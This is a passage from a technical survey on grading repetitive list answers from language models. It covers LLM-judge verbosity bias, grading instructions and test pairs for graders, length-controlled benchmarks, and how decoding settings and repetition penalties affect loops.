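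Soumik did not perfectly separate padding from content. He reports that the expanded answer was sometimes shorter than the original. Because he scored every verdict by actual length, the unpadded answer counted as the longer one in those pairs. The padding also came from a single model and consisted of elaboration, which a reader may find more useful than a repeated item.

### Judges of 2026

Newer judges seem to treat padding differently. In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff's *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* compared GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o with five current models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other. GPT-4-Turbo had written padding for the weaker answer, and the researchers added a second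 test with padding on the better one. The judges' prompt included an instruction to ignore length.

Padding the weaker of two answers can show that a judge rewards length, because the padded answer may then win. To detect a judge that punishes length, the test has to pad the better answer and see whether it loses, because the weaker answer would lose even without padding.

Judges sometimes change their verdict when they see the same prompt again, so the researchers subtracted these chance changes:

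excess = (share of verdicts changed by padding) − (share changed by repeating the prompt)

If padding changes 12% of a judge's verdicts and simple repetition changes 2%, the excess is 10 percentage points. Lukassen and colleagues called a judge biased only if the whole 95% confidence interval for this excess lay above 5 points.

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, while the 2026 judges penalised them. All five met the threshold for bias when the better answer was padded. They did not ignore length even when told to.

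Some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable, because the better answer was better for its clarity, and padding may have made it less clear. For a list with repeated items, a judge that penalises padding is safer than one that rewards it. But the padding in this study was elaboration, and a judge can penalise wordy explanations without detecting that item 14 repeats item 3.

The researchers also tested eight typed decision models, which cost far less to run and return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. Only three of the eight were biased when the better answer was padded. Across all the biases in the study, these models and the 2026 LLM judges tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. Adding a second judge of the other kind may therefore not catch the first judge's mistakes.

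*Reliability without Validity* (2026), another large comparison, found hardly any preference for length. Verbosity bias was below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-bench, and below 0.005 for 17 of them. GPT-4o-mini had the highest, at 0.010. The study used one set of grading instructions and a fixed measure based on differences in length. It warns against assuming that the bias has disappeared from other tasks. Its scores can't be compared directly with Soumik's +0.44 because the scales differ.

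These results can all be correct, because a judge may show little preference for length across ordinary answers and still react to deliberate padding. None of the three studies tested whether recent judges notice reworded items in a long list.

### How people rate repetition

People can overlook repetition even when told to look for it. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) inserted redundant phrases into summaries and other short texts. One summary described a man who doesn't know which brand to choose, and they changed this to which brand he should "choose and make the selection of". The grading instructions defined fluent text as non-repetitive and mentioned duplication as a fault.

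GPT-3.5 lowered its fluency score for repetitive text by an average of only 0.20 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for text with spelling mistakes. The human annotators, who saw the repetitive and non-repetitive versions side by side, did not mark the repetitive one as less fluent either. They told the researchers that repetition is common and easy to ignore.

GPT-4 also penalised repetition lightly. It lowered its overall quality score by 0.37 for redundant phrases, 0.77 for a deleted sentence and 3.54 for statements that contradicted the source.

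The number of comparisons can't explain these results, because the redundant words were right beside the words they repeated. The annotators may have noticed them and thought they didn't matter. Hu and colleagues suggest that language models learned the same tolerance from their training data, but they did not test this. The human part of the study was also narrow, with 40 annotators but only four original texts, and a redundant phrase in a sentence is less of a problem for the reader than a duplicate in a list of requested items.

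The crowdworker instructions in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) included the question "if there is a list in the response, are any items repeated?" The crowdworkers checked answers from models that had been instructed to write in different styles, but they could not see those instructions. The researchers then checked a sample of about 300 answers themselves.

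| Style of the answers | Repetition found by crowdworkers | Repetition found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Cautious | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Assertive | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Simple language | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Complex language | 3.2% | 15.2% |

The researchers found three times as much repetition in the complex answers as in the default ones, while the crowdworkers found it at the same rate in both. Compared with the default answers, the assertive ones had twice as much repetition according to the researchers, but less according to the crowdworkers. A confident or learned style seems to make repeats harder to notice, or to make readers less willing to call them a fault.

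The sample has roughly 60 answers per style, so 15.2% is only about nine answers. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they call their labels a useful estimate rather than an unbiased standard.

People do sometimes penalise repetition. In an earlier part of the same study, one group of annotators rated the overall quality of 900 answers, and another group checked them for errors. Ratings rose with length up to a point and then fell. Hosking and colleagues attribute part of the fall to repetition, which became more common as answers grew longer. The raters were free to use their own criteria, so some evidently disliked repetition without being told to look for it.

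People in the study did not always prefer longer answers. They seem to like extra length until the repetition becomes obvious, although the study measured a correlation, and very long answers can be tiresome for other reasons too. LLM judges may favour length more than people do, as earlier research cited by Lukassen and colleagues found.

### Is it wrong to prefer the longer answer?

Longer answers are often better. A complete list of the 88 constellations is longer than one that stops at 48, and a grader should prefer it. When Soumik's judges compared complete answers with shortened ones, they chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. Telling a judge that already works well to favour short answers could therefore make it less accurate.

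But those results can't show that a preference for length is harmless. A judge that looked only at length would also choose the complete answer every time, and it would score +1.00 on the padded pairs. Llama's 88% on the first test and +0.44 on the second show that it used more than length, but padding still influenced it. The shortened answers were also an easy test, because a text that stops after 40% of its content may look unfinished even to a grader who doesn't know what is missing.

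A grader who has no time to check the content can use length as a guide, as long as longer answers usually contain more. But repetition makes an answer longer without adding content. Gemma's collapsed constellation list is as long as a complete one, so a grader who counted items would give both full marks.

A second explanation of the same fact may help a beginner, and an example can make an abstract point clear even if it adds no new information. Some of Soumik's judges may therefore have preferred the longer answer for reasons that a user would share, so his rule that a padded pair should always be a tie is open to dispute.

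Repetition is harder to defend in a list that is meant to contain different items. Someone who asks for ten ways to sleep better and gets five, each worded in two ways, has received half of what they asked for. The reworded copies take time to read and hide the shortage. In Zheng and colleagues' test, the original answer already contained everything in the padded one, so it is hard to justify preferring the padded version.

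A judge that slightly favours length may do little harm when ranking a few answers, but if developers use its verdicts in training, even a slight preference can teach a model to write longer answers, whether or not they contain more. Lukassen and colleagues note that reward models have also shown a preference for longer answers.

### Obvious loops and reworded repeats

Graders are much less likely to mistake obvious repetition for thoroughness. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the models had to give three ways in which the US central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA-13B, a model without instruction tuning, first gave "Increasing the money supply", then expanded the same phrase for the other two. GPT-4 called this answer repetitive and preferred the other answer, which gave three separate examples. This was an easy case, because the preferred answer was also longer and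 more detailed.

Newer evidence supports this. When Lazaridis and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol check for loops, it mostly agreed with the human labels. But it was working from clear definitions, which is different from noticing loops while grading overall quality.

A run of identical lines is easy to find because the grader only has to compare each line with the one before. For a list of 88 lines, that takes 87 comparisons instead of the 3,828 needed to compare every pair. But a grader who reads the first 20 entries and skips to the end can still miss the repeated Volans lines.

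The main risk is that a grader counts reworded repeats as separate points. The repeats may be far apart, so the grader has to look beyond neighbouring entries and compare meaning as well as wording. Each copy also looks sensible when read alone, as the two caffeine tips do.

Automatic checks do little to reduce this risk. Software can remove exact copies before grading, but reworded ones still reach the person or LLM judge. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 rewarded such reworded repeats in 21 of 23 cases. The 2026 judges' bias against padding is encouraging, but evaluators should test a judge on lists with reworded items before relying on it.

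## Writing grading instructions and testing the grader

A grader who gives an answer one overall mark may never compare its items with each other, so good grading instructions require that comparison before the grader judges quality. The evaluator can test the instructions by giving the grader answers with known faults.

### A grading procedure

People and LLM judges can follow the same four steps:

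1. Decide what counts as one item for this request.
2. Go through the answer from the top and list the distinct items. Mark each later entry as new or as a repeat of a particular earlier item.
3. Grade the distinct items for correctness and usefulness.
4. Apply a deduction for repetition that the instructions state in advance.

The list comes first so that the grader has evidence to work from. Tapwal and colleagues found that padding had the least effect on judges required to quote evidence before scoring. The judge prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) similarly requires an explanation before the yes-or-no verdict.

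An LLM judge could receive these instructions:

> Copy each item in the answer and label it "new" or "repeat of item N". An item is a repeat if it adds nothing to the earlier items, even if the wording differs. Items that look similar but give different information are new. If the request calls for the same value more than once, those entries are also new. Only new items count towards the number the user asked for. Mark each new item as correct or incorrect. Do not reward an answer for its length, number of entries or layout. Do not penalise length if the extra text is useful. Return the labelled list, then the number of correct new items, incorrect new items and repeats. Do not give an overall score.

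Asking for counts makes the judge's work easy to check. *MoNaCo* (2025), a benchmark of questions that require many documents to answer, asks its judge for the number of unique answers in a response, including wrong ones. The prompt includes the instruction "Be sure to provide a number, not an estimate!"

The grader's output also needs a separate field for repeats. *Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting* (2026) instructs its judge to merge different names for the same thing, such as "fire truck" and "fire engine". But the judge returns only lists of correct, wrong and missing items, so its output doesn't show how often the answer repeated itself.

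Software should calculate the score, because a judge can identify a fault without deducting anything for it. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, found explanations that mentioned an error although the score had not changed. One possible rule is:

score = correct distinct items − 0.5 × incorrect items − 0.25 × repeats

with a minimum of 0. The weights are a judgement call, but an incorrect item should cost more than a repeat.

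### A worked pair

Suppose a user asks for ten tips for better sleep. Answer A gives only the five tips in the left column. Answer B gives the same five, then the five in the right column.

| Tips 1–5, in both answers | Tips 6–10, only in B |
|---|---|
| 1. Avoid caffeine in the evening | 6. Stick to a regular bedtime |
| 2. Keep the bedroom dark | 7. Skip coffee late in the day |
| 3. Go to bed at the same time every night | 8. Don't let the bedroom get too warm |
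| 4. Keep the bedroom cool | 9. Block out any light in the room |
| 5. Get some daylight in the morning | 10. Spend time outdoors soon after waking |

A is better. Both answers contain the same five tips, but B takes twice as long to read. Under the rule above, A scores 5 points and B scores 3.75. If the evaluator has decided not to penalise repeats, the two answers tie.

A grader who prefers B will probably reason that it "provides all ten tips and covers the topic more thoroughly, while A is incomplete". This confuses ten entries with ten tips. The instruction that only new items count towards the requested number prevents the mistake. For a direct comparison, the evaluator can add:

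> List the distinct items in each answer before comparing them. If both answers contain the same items, neither is more complete. Prefer the one with fewer repeats.

The verdict could change if the later tips added new information. If tip 7 were "Skip coffee after 2 p.m., because caffeine stays in the body for hours", it would give a time and a reason that tip 1 lacks. The grader should credit this as a better version of tip 1 but still count only five tips.

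### A yes-or-no criterion for repetition

Some evaluations only need to detect whether repetition has spoiled an answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a criterion for this in its study of hybrid-thinking models, which can answer with or without a separate reasoning phase. Its judge checks for four faults, including "Response Repetition", in answers to 2,415 prompts with images.

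The judge marks an answer 1 if unnecessary repetition clearly harms its efficiency, readability or quality. This covers four cases:

- The answer gives the same conclusion, recommendation or disclaimer several times in a row or very often.
- Several sections, such as the analysis, summary and final answer, restate the same information without adding to it, even in new words.
- Paragraphs mostly paraphrase one another.
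- The reasoning keeps returning to the same candidates or clues, or keeps rejecting and recalculating the same result.

The judge marks an answer 0 in these cases:

- The answer repeats a key point a limited number of times for emphasis.
- A list or series of steps has to repeat some wording, but its items differ in substance.
- The answer contains one useful self-correction, or one closing sentence that restates the result.

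For example, an answer gets 1 if it names a painting and its artist in the heading and then repeats those details under "Basic Information". A worked solution that ends by restating its result in one sentence gets 0. Under the instructions, length, many steps and detailed explanation are not faults in themselves. The judge must justify each mark in one sentence.

Wang and colleagues tested five judge models, some of them both with and without access to the images, on 2,500 human-labelled answers. The judges' F1 scores ranged from 81.6% to 88.2% for repetition, compared with 56.1% to 62.5% for contradictions. The researchers chose a sample in which about 70% of the answers were likely to contain at least one of the four faults, so precision would probably be lower on ordinary answers. The test also covered all kinds of repetition, so it doesn't show how well the judges find a reworded item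 40 entries after the original.

The instructions should state clearly that 1 means a fault, because "yes" is good in most grading schemes. The prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* uses several lines to explain that a good answer should get "false" on a criterion that describes something undesirable.

#### Adding a severity scale

With a yes-or-no mark, a list with four repeats can get the same 1 as a list with 40. A developer who reduced the repeats in the constellation list from 40 to four might therefore see no improvement. A severity scale would show it:

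| Severity | Share of entries that are repeats |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Up to 10% |
| 2 | Over 10%, up to one third |
| 3 | More than one third |

On this scale the list would improve from 3 to 1. The boundaries between levels are arbitrary, and a grader who estimates severity by eye may be inconsistent near them. It is better to have the grader label the items and let software calculate the level from the labels.

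### One overall grade or separate criteria

Teachers have long faced the same choice. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) explains that a holistic rubric, which gives one overall judgement, is faster to use, but an analytic rubric, which scores each criterion separately, gives more information. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, similarly argues that a single score can't show why it was given or support a detailed diagnosis. For example, a list could score 6 out of 10 because it was repetitive, wrong or too short.

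Separate criteria may also reduce the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every mark. For example, a grader who likes a list's neat layout might be lenient about its repeats. To reduce this effect, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges assess one criterion at a time in its main experiments.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found no credible evidence that LLM judges show more halo than trained human raters. However, the result depended heavily on how the researchers calibrated the scores, so they consider the question unresolved.

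More detailed criteria don't always make a judge better at finding faults. Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo score long answers before and after adding errors to them. The score did not change for 57% of the damaged answers when they asked only for an explanation and a score, and for 85% when they used a rubric. The judge was also less likely to change its score after harmless edits when it had the rubric, so the rubric seems to have made it less responsive to changes of any kind. The rubric used a three-point scale, which leaves little room for small deductions, and a five-point scale helped slightly.

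For lists, a reasonable compromise is to give separate marks for content and repetition, and to base the repetition mark on labelled items.

### Single answers or pairs

A judge can score each answer alone or choose the better of two. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using four Llama and Qwen models as judges. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to be wordier, more assertive or more flattering.

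Wordier text reversed 35.2% of preferences when the judges compared pairs, but only 9.25% when they scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 7. The other two changes had almost the same results.

In another test, judges assessed only how well answers followed formatting instructions, and the answers in each pair did so equally well. When the judges scored the answers separately, they gave equal scores to 85–93% of pairs. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2–7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties and said to ignore length. A judge that so rarely declares a tie could easily choose between answers A and B above by their number of entries.

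Scoring answers separately is not always better than comparing them directly, because a judge that gives both answers 6 out of 7 has also failed to penalise B. The safest method is to list and count the items in each answer separately, then compare the resulting scores. If the scores are equal, a direct comparison can still decide between the answers, for example by which one is clearer.

### Removing repeats with software or with the judge

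Software can remove exact copies before the judge reads the answer. This takes little compute, is consistent, and shortens the judge's input. But it also hides these repeats from the judge, so the software has to count the copies it removes and include them in the deduction. The judge still has to find the reworded repeats.

A judge that does all the grading can catch these too, but it may miss some in a long list. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that judging a whole list at once agreed poorly with human evaluation. They report that a judge tends to accept the full list if most of its items look plausible. In ListQA, the judge therefore assesses one matched pair of items at a time.

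In KnowledgeBerg, Zhang and colleagues use software to standardise the spelling and format of entries and match them to the answer key. The judge then considers only the unmatched entries.

The same division works for lists without a key. Software labels the exact copies but leaves them in place, and the judge compares each remaining entry with the distinct items before it. For a long list, the evaluator can send the judge one entry at a time. This needs more calls, but each one gives the judge a specific question, such as whether tip 7 adds anything to tips 1–6.

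### What length control can and cannot correct

Automated comparisons often adjust their results for length instead of looking for repeats. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) developed the adjustment in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* for a benchmark with 805 instructions. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the model's score is its win rate.

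They fit a formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = logistic(M + φ × tanh(d / s) + I)

The function logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. M is the quality of the model relative to the baseline, and I is the difficulty of the instruction. The length difference between the two answers is d, and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function makes each further increase in the length difference matter less. The weight φ, fitted separately for each model, measures how strongly length affects that model's results.

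The correction to the win rate sets the length term to 0. Suppose M and I are 0, φ is 1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the formula predicts a 68% chance of winning with the length term and 50% without it.

The correction makes the benchmark much harder to manipulate. When the researchers told the baseline model to be concise or detailed, its uncorrected win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. After correction, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people compare models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

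But the length term depends only on the number of characters or words. If answer C had ten different sleep tips and was as long as B, d would be the same for both. The method can therefore apply the same correction to a model that wins because its longer answers repeat themselves and to one that wins because its longer answers contain more information. It estimates what a model's win rate would be at equal length, averaged over many instructions. It doesn't correct the judge's verdict on a particular pair or identify which answer contains repeats.

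Correcting for length can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and of similar length. The resulting set of answers had an uncorrected win rate of 3.7% but a corrected rate of 25.9%, because the formula attributed the losses to length. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

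Another approach is to compare answers of similar length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes AdapAlpaca, a version of the benchmark that does this. AdapAlpaca's developers argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, which is also a reason not to remove the whole effect of length. Comparing B with C at equal length would remove B's advantage, but the judge would still have to notice that only C has ten tips.

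### Testing a grader with answers made worse on purpose

An evaluator can create a test with a known verdict by damaging a good answer. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) uses this method to test judges in several languages without human labels. One of its tests adds repeated sentences to an answer, which makes it longer and worse. The judge compares the original with the padded version in both orders and can choose either or call a tie.

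The score for this test is called verbosity susceptibility:

v = (times the judge chose the padded answer) / (all judgements on padded pairs)

A tie counts as a judgement but not as a failure. KC tested one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Language | Chose the padded answer | Out of 40 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7.5% | 3 |
| Arabic | 17.5% | 7 |
| Swahili | 17.5% | 7 |
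| Hindi | 25% | 10 |

The judge may handle repetition worse in Hindi than in English, but the evidence is weak. The test used only ten original answers per language, each padded to two degrees and shown in two orders. If the resulting 40 judgements per language were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 2–20% for English and 13–41% for Hindi. The real uncertainty is larger because the judgements share the same ten answers. KC says the sample is too small for choosing between judges.

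BabelJudge also combines several measures into a reliability score, which can hide this fault. The score penalises verbosity only when v exceeds 50%, so Hindi has the highest reliability of the four languages (0.714) despite having the highest susceptibility. An evaluator concerned about repetition should look at v itself.

Since the added sentences are copies, the test doesn't show whether a judge can find reworded repeats. To test that, an evaluator can have a language model reword some of the items, as in the repetitive-list test, and scatter the reworded versions through the list. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) has a prompt for a similar purpose, with instructions to make additions "relevant to the topic but semantically redundant" and to include no new information. The evaluator should also vary the number of repeats, because a judge that detects repetition when there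 are five repeats may miss it when there is only one.

Showing both orders reveals whether position affected the verdict, but the evaluator should record the two verdicts separately. A common shortcut is to call the pair a tie when the verdicts disagree. Soumik tried this on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal. The shortcut lowered the accuracy of all five judges, by 1.5 to 11 percentage points, because it replaced some correct verdicts with ties.

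#### Testing the instructions

A judge may also fail to follow the criterion it receives. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct pairs of medical answers, one written to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. The judge should have given the two answers opposite verdicts, but it did so in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When the researchers kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion, the verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another.

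Some of the test answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, and the judge was a small model. But an evaluator can easily run a similar check for repetition by asking the judge about the same list twice, once with "Does any item repeat an earlier one?" and once with "Is every item different from the earlier ones?" A judge that answers yes to both is not applying the criterion.

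### The Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software from the RAND Corporation that creates a wider range of tests. The software can rewrite an answer so that the correct mark changes, or alter only its layout, wording or length so that the mark should stay the same. It also resubmits unchanged answers to measure how consistent the judge is. People can accept, edit or reject each test item before it goes to the judge.

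GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick graded three sets of written answers. FORTRESS and HarmBench mostly require yes-or-no decisions about harmful content, while PERSUADE consists of school essays scored from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the models gave the expected mark, averaged over all four.

| Benchmark | Longer version, same content | Unchanged answer, resubmitted |
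|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS | 65.0% | 83.3% |
| HarmBench | 76.7% | 68.2% |
| PERSUADE | 42.5% | 37.5% |

The last column is needed to interpret the one before it. On PERSUADE, the judges often missed the expected mark for longer essays, but they did no better on unchanged essays, so length was probably not the main problem. Only FORTRESS shows a drop that length might explain. Most tests used about ten answers, so even that result is tentative.

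No judge was reliable on all the benchmarks, and the judges were least reliable on the six-point scale. Llama 4 Maverick was usually the most reliable judge, and it was also the cheapest.

The need for human review depended on the task. Reviewers accepted all the altered answers for these three benchmarks without edits, but when the software tried to make 16 records of AI agents carrying out tasks worse, reviewers had to change 14 of them. An evaluator who generates reworded repeats should read them too, because a rewording that adds a useful detail is no longer a repeat.

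The harness's longer versions contain extra explanation rather than repeated items, so an evaluator has to add pairs made specifically to test a grader of lists.

### Controls with useful extra content

A judge that always chooses the shorter answer would pass every test that adds repeats to one of two answers. It would also choose five sleep tips over ten, even if all ten were different. This risk is realistic, given the 2026 judges that penalised padding in Lukassen and colleagues' tests. The test set therefore needs pairs in which the longer answer should win.

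| First answer | Second answer | Right verdict | Likely fault if the grader disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tips | The same five and five restatements | First | Rewards length or number of entries |
| Five tips | The same five and five new ones | Second | Penalises length |
| Five tips | The same five, each with a useful reason | Second | Treats explanation as repetition |
| Tips including "Keep the bedroom dark" | The same tips and "Keep the bedroom cool" | Second | Merges similar items |
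| Five tips | An identical copy | Tie | Favours a position |

To make a shorter version for these controls, it is better to remove items from the middle of a list and renumber the rest, because cutting off the end can make the list look unfinished.

The evaluator should report the error rate for each kind of pair separately. Suppose a change to the instructions lowers a grader's error rate from 10% to 2% on padded pairs but raises it from 10% to 30% on pairs with new tips. The change has mostly made the grader favour short answers, but a test with only padded pairs would show a clear improvement.

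The pairs should come from many different source answers, because the grader tends to make the same mistake on several versions of one list. As with loop rates, dozens of independent lists may be needed to reveal a rare failure. The evaluator should also set aside half of the lists while revising the instructions and use them only for the final test. Otherwise the instructions may work for the sleep tips used to write them but fail on other topics.

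## Choosing decoding settings that let a model leave a loop

When a model repeats itself, changing the decoding settings is the easiest remedy to try first, because it needs no training. People who run open models themselves can change all the settings, while hosted services usually offer only a few.

Several common decoding settings make a loop harder to leave. In October 2026, Chen and Wang explained why by calculating the model's chance of leaving loops that had already started.

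### How long a loop lasts

As long as a loop continues, each new token is known in advance, and so is all the text the model reads before writing it. The chance of continuing is therefore a fixed number at each step. Multiplying these numbers gives the probability that the loop survives m more copies:

P(m more copies) = Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Q_m

Q₁ is the probability that the model writes the next copy in full, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Q₂ is the same probability for the copy after that, and so on.

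Small differences in the probability of each token can determine whether a loop ends after a few lines or fills the page. If a loop is ten tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.999, the chance that the model stays in the loop for 100 copies, or 1,000 tokens, is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. At 0.99 per token the chance is only about 1 in 23,000, and at 0.9999 it is 90%.

Each repetition makes another more likely, an effect called self-reinforcement, so a loop becomes harder to leave the longer it runs. Chen and Wang measured this effect in eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated sentences, lines of dialogue, list items and pieces of code up to 200 times and recorded the probability of every token.

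The formula also applies to the list of Volans, because the line numbers change predictably. But these measurements, like those of Xu and colleagues, cover only exact copies.

### How a sampling rule can remove the exit

Top-p sampling can make a very likely continuation certain. Suppose the threshold p is 0.9 and the next token of the loop has a probability of 0.92. That token reaches the threshold by itself, so the software drops every other token and rescales 0.92 to 1. The model then cannot leave the loop at this position. If the loop token's probability were 0.88, the software would keep at least one more token to reach 0.9, and the model could still leave.

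Other sampling rules lock under different conditions. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction f of the top token's. Let q be the probability of the loop token and r the probability of its strongest rival:

- **Top-p** locks if q ≥ p, for any threshold p above 0.5.
- **Min-p** locks if r < f × q.
- **Greedy decoding** locks if q > r.

Greedy decoding locks into a loop most easily, because the loop token only has to be more probable than any other token. Min-p sampling can also lock while the other tokens still have substantial combined probability. With f = 0.1 and a loop token at 0.6, min-p removes every token below 0.06. If no other token reaches that threshold, the model can only choose the loop token, even though the others have a combined probability of 0.4.

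If every token of the loop locks and stays locked, the survival probability rises from 0.37 to 1, and only the length limit can end the answer. In half of the test sentences, every token's probability had passed 0.9 after 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model.

### Lower and higher temperatures

Lowering the temperature can raise a loop token's probability to the top-p threshold, which locks the loop because no other token can then be sampled. For example, if the loop token has a probability of 0.83 and a single rival has 0.17, a temperature of 0.7 raises the loop token to 0.91, enough to lock at p = 0.9. In general, a temperature of 0.7 lowers the original probability that guarantees a lock at this setting from 0.9 to 0.823.

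This happens only if the software applies temperature before top-p, as Hugging Face's Transformers library does. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, applies top-p first by default, so temperature doesn't affect which positions lock.

Pure sampling draws from all tokens without a cut-off, so every token keeps some chance of being chosen and the model is never locked in a loop, though it can stay in one for a very long time. After 200 copies of the repeated text, the typical chance of leaving during the next copy ranged from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 6,300 across the eleven models. At 1 in 6,300, a ten-token loop would run for about 63,000 more tokens on average.

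Chen and Wang counted loops in 360 answers to prompts for structured output, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. At a temperature of 0.6 without any cut-off, 53 answers from Qwen3-4B looped until the limit, compared with 59 under the developers' recommended settings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 40 and 54. At a temperature of 1, they fell to 24 and 0.

#### Higher temperature as a remedy

Raising the temperature can reduce looping, but it can also ruin the text. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made ten models write 16,000 tokens of fiction without letting them stop. An LLM judge scored parts of each text from 1 to 10. With top-p at 0.9, 95% of the texts ended in a loop at temperature 1, 5% at 1.5 and none at 2. But the average score for the opening fell from 5.2 to 1.5 and then to 1.0, which in practice meant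 strings of unrelated words.

A high temperature flattens the probabilities, so top-p has to keep many more tokens to reach 90% of the total probability. It typically kept two tokens at temperature 1 and about 90,000 at temperature 2.

A rule called top-nσ avoids this. It keeps the tokens whose raw score is within n standard deviations of the highest, and temperature doesn't change which tokens those are. Openings written with it scored 5.1 at temperature 2, almost the same as at temperature 1, but 71% of the texts still looped.

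The researchers also tried forcing the software to keep at least two tokens at every step, which makes a lock impossible. At temperature 1 this did almost nothing, because a second token with a probability of one in a million is never drawn in practice. At temperature 2, combined with top-nσ, it reduced loops from 75% to 2% without lowering the quality score. However, it also made coding agents write 9.6 malformed commands per task instead of 0.06, because often only one next token is correct in a command.

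In a list, more randomness also tends to replace repeated items with made-up ones, as Ivgi and colleagues found with Pythia-12B. If a model can't recall another episode of *Firefly*, sampling more randomly won't supply the title. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* similarly concludes that raising the temperature reduces looping without correcting the learning errors that cause it.

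### Penalties on single tokens

Another approach is to use a repetition penalty, which makes repeated tokens less likely. A model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and the software converts these scores into probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Before the conversion, the penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared.

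The two simplest penalties subtract an amount from the logit z of a token that has already appeared:

presence penalty: z′ = z − β

frequency penalty: z′ = z − α × (number of times the token has appeared)

OpenAI's interfaces for developers use both, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

A presence penalty is bounded, because it is the same after the hundredth copy as after the first. It only raises the probability at which a loop locks. If a penalty d applies to the loop token and top-p comes afterwards, the position still locks whenever

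ln(q / (1 − q)) − d ≥ ln(p / (1 − p))

Here ln(q / (1 − q)) is the log-odds of the loop token. For p = 0.9 the right-hand side is 2.2, so a penalty of 2 raises the log-odds threshold to 4.2, which moves the threshold for q from 0.9 to 0.985. A penalty of 3 would raise the log-odds threshold to 5.2, or q = 0.9945. After 200 copies, however, typical log-odds in the eleven models ranged from 6 to 18, above both thresholds. If the rival tokens have also appeared before, the penalty may apply to them too, and it then lowers the loop token's log-odds by even less.

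A frequency penalty grows each time a loop repeats, so it should eventually let the model leave the loop, but only if the software counts tokens over a long enough stretch of text. By default, llama.cpp counts only the last 64 tokens, so a token that occurs once per copy of a ten-token loop is counted at most seven times. A frequency penalty of 0.5 therefore lowers that token's logit by at most 3.5.

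Counting over the whole text causes a different problem, because the penalty on common tokens keeps growing. After 100 commas, a frequency penalty of 0.3 lowers the logit of the next comma by 30, which makes it practically impossible. Ginart and colleagues give an example from a long piece of reasoning, in which QwQ-32B repeated one token until the penalty grew too large, then switched to another token and repeated that.

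#### The multiplicative penalty

Many programs offer a setting called "repetition penalty" that multiplies or divides instead of subtracting. For a token that has already appeared, with a penalty θ greater than 1:

z′ = z / θ if z is positive

z′ = z × θ if z is negative

*Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) shows that a repetition penalty's effect depends on where a model places the zero of its logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but it changes the effect of the penalty. Suppose a repeated token has a logit of 10, a new one has 8, and θ is 1.3. The penalty lowers the repeated token to 7.7, below the new one. If the model had placed all its logits 15 lower, the two would start at −5 and −7, and the penalty would lower the repeated token only to −6.5, still above the new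 one.

The share of repeated tokens with positive logits was 17% in GPT-2 and 95% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so a setting that works well for one model may be too weak or too strong for another.

The multiplicative penalty can also damage formats that need the same symbols again and again. JSON, a common format for structured data, is full of quotation marks, commas and brackets. A correct symbol with a positive logit z loses first place to a new token if its lead is smaller than

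z × (1 − 1/θ)

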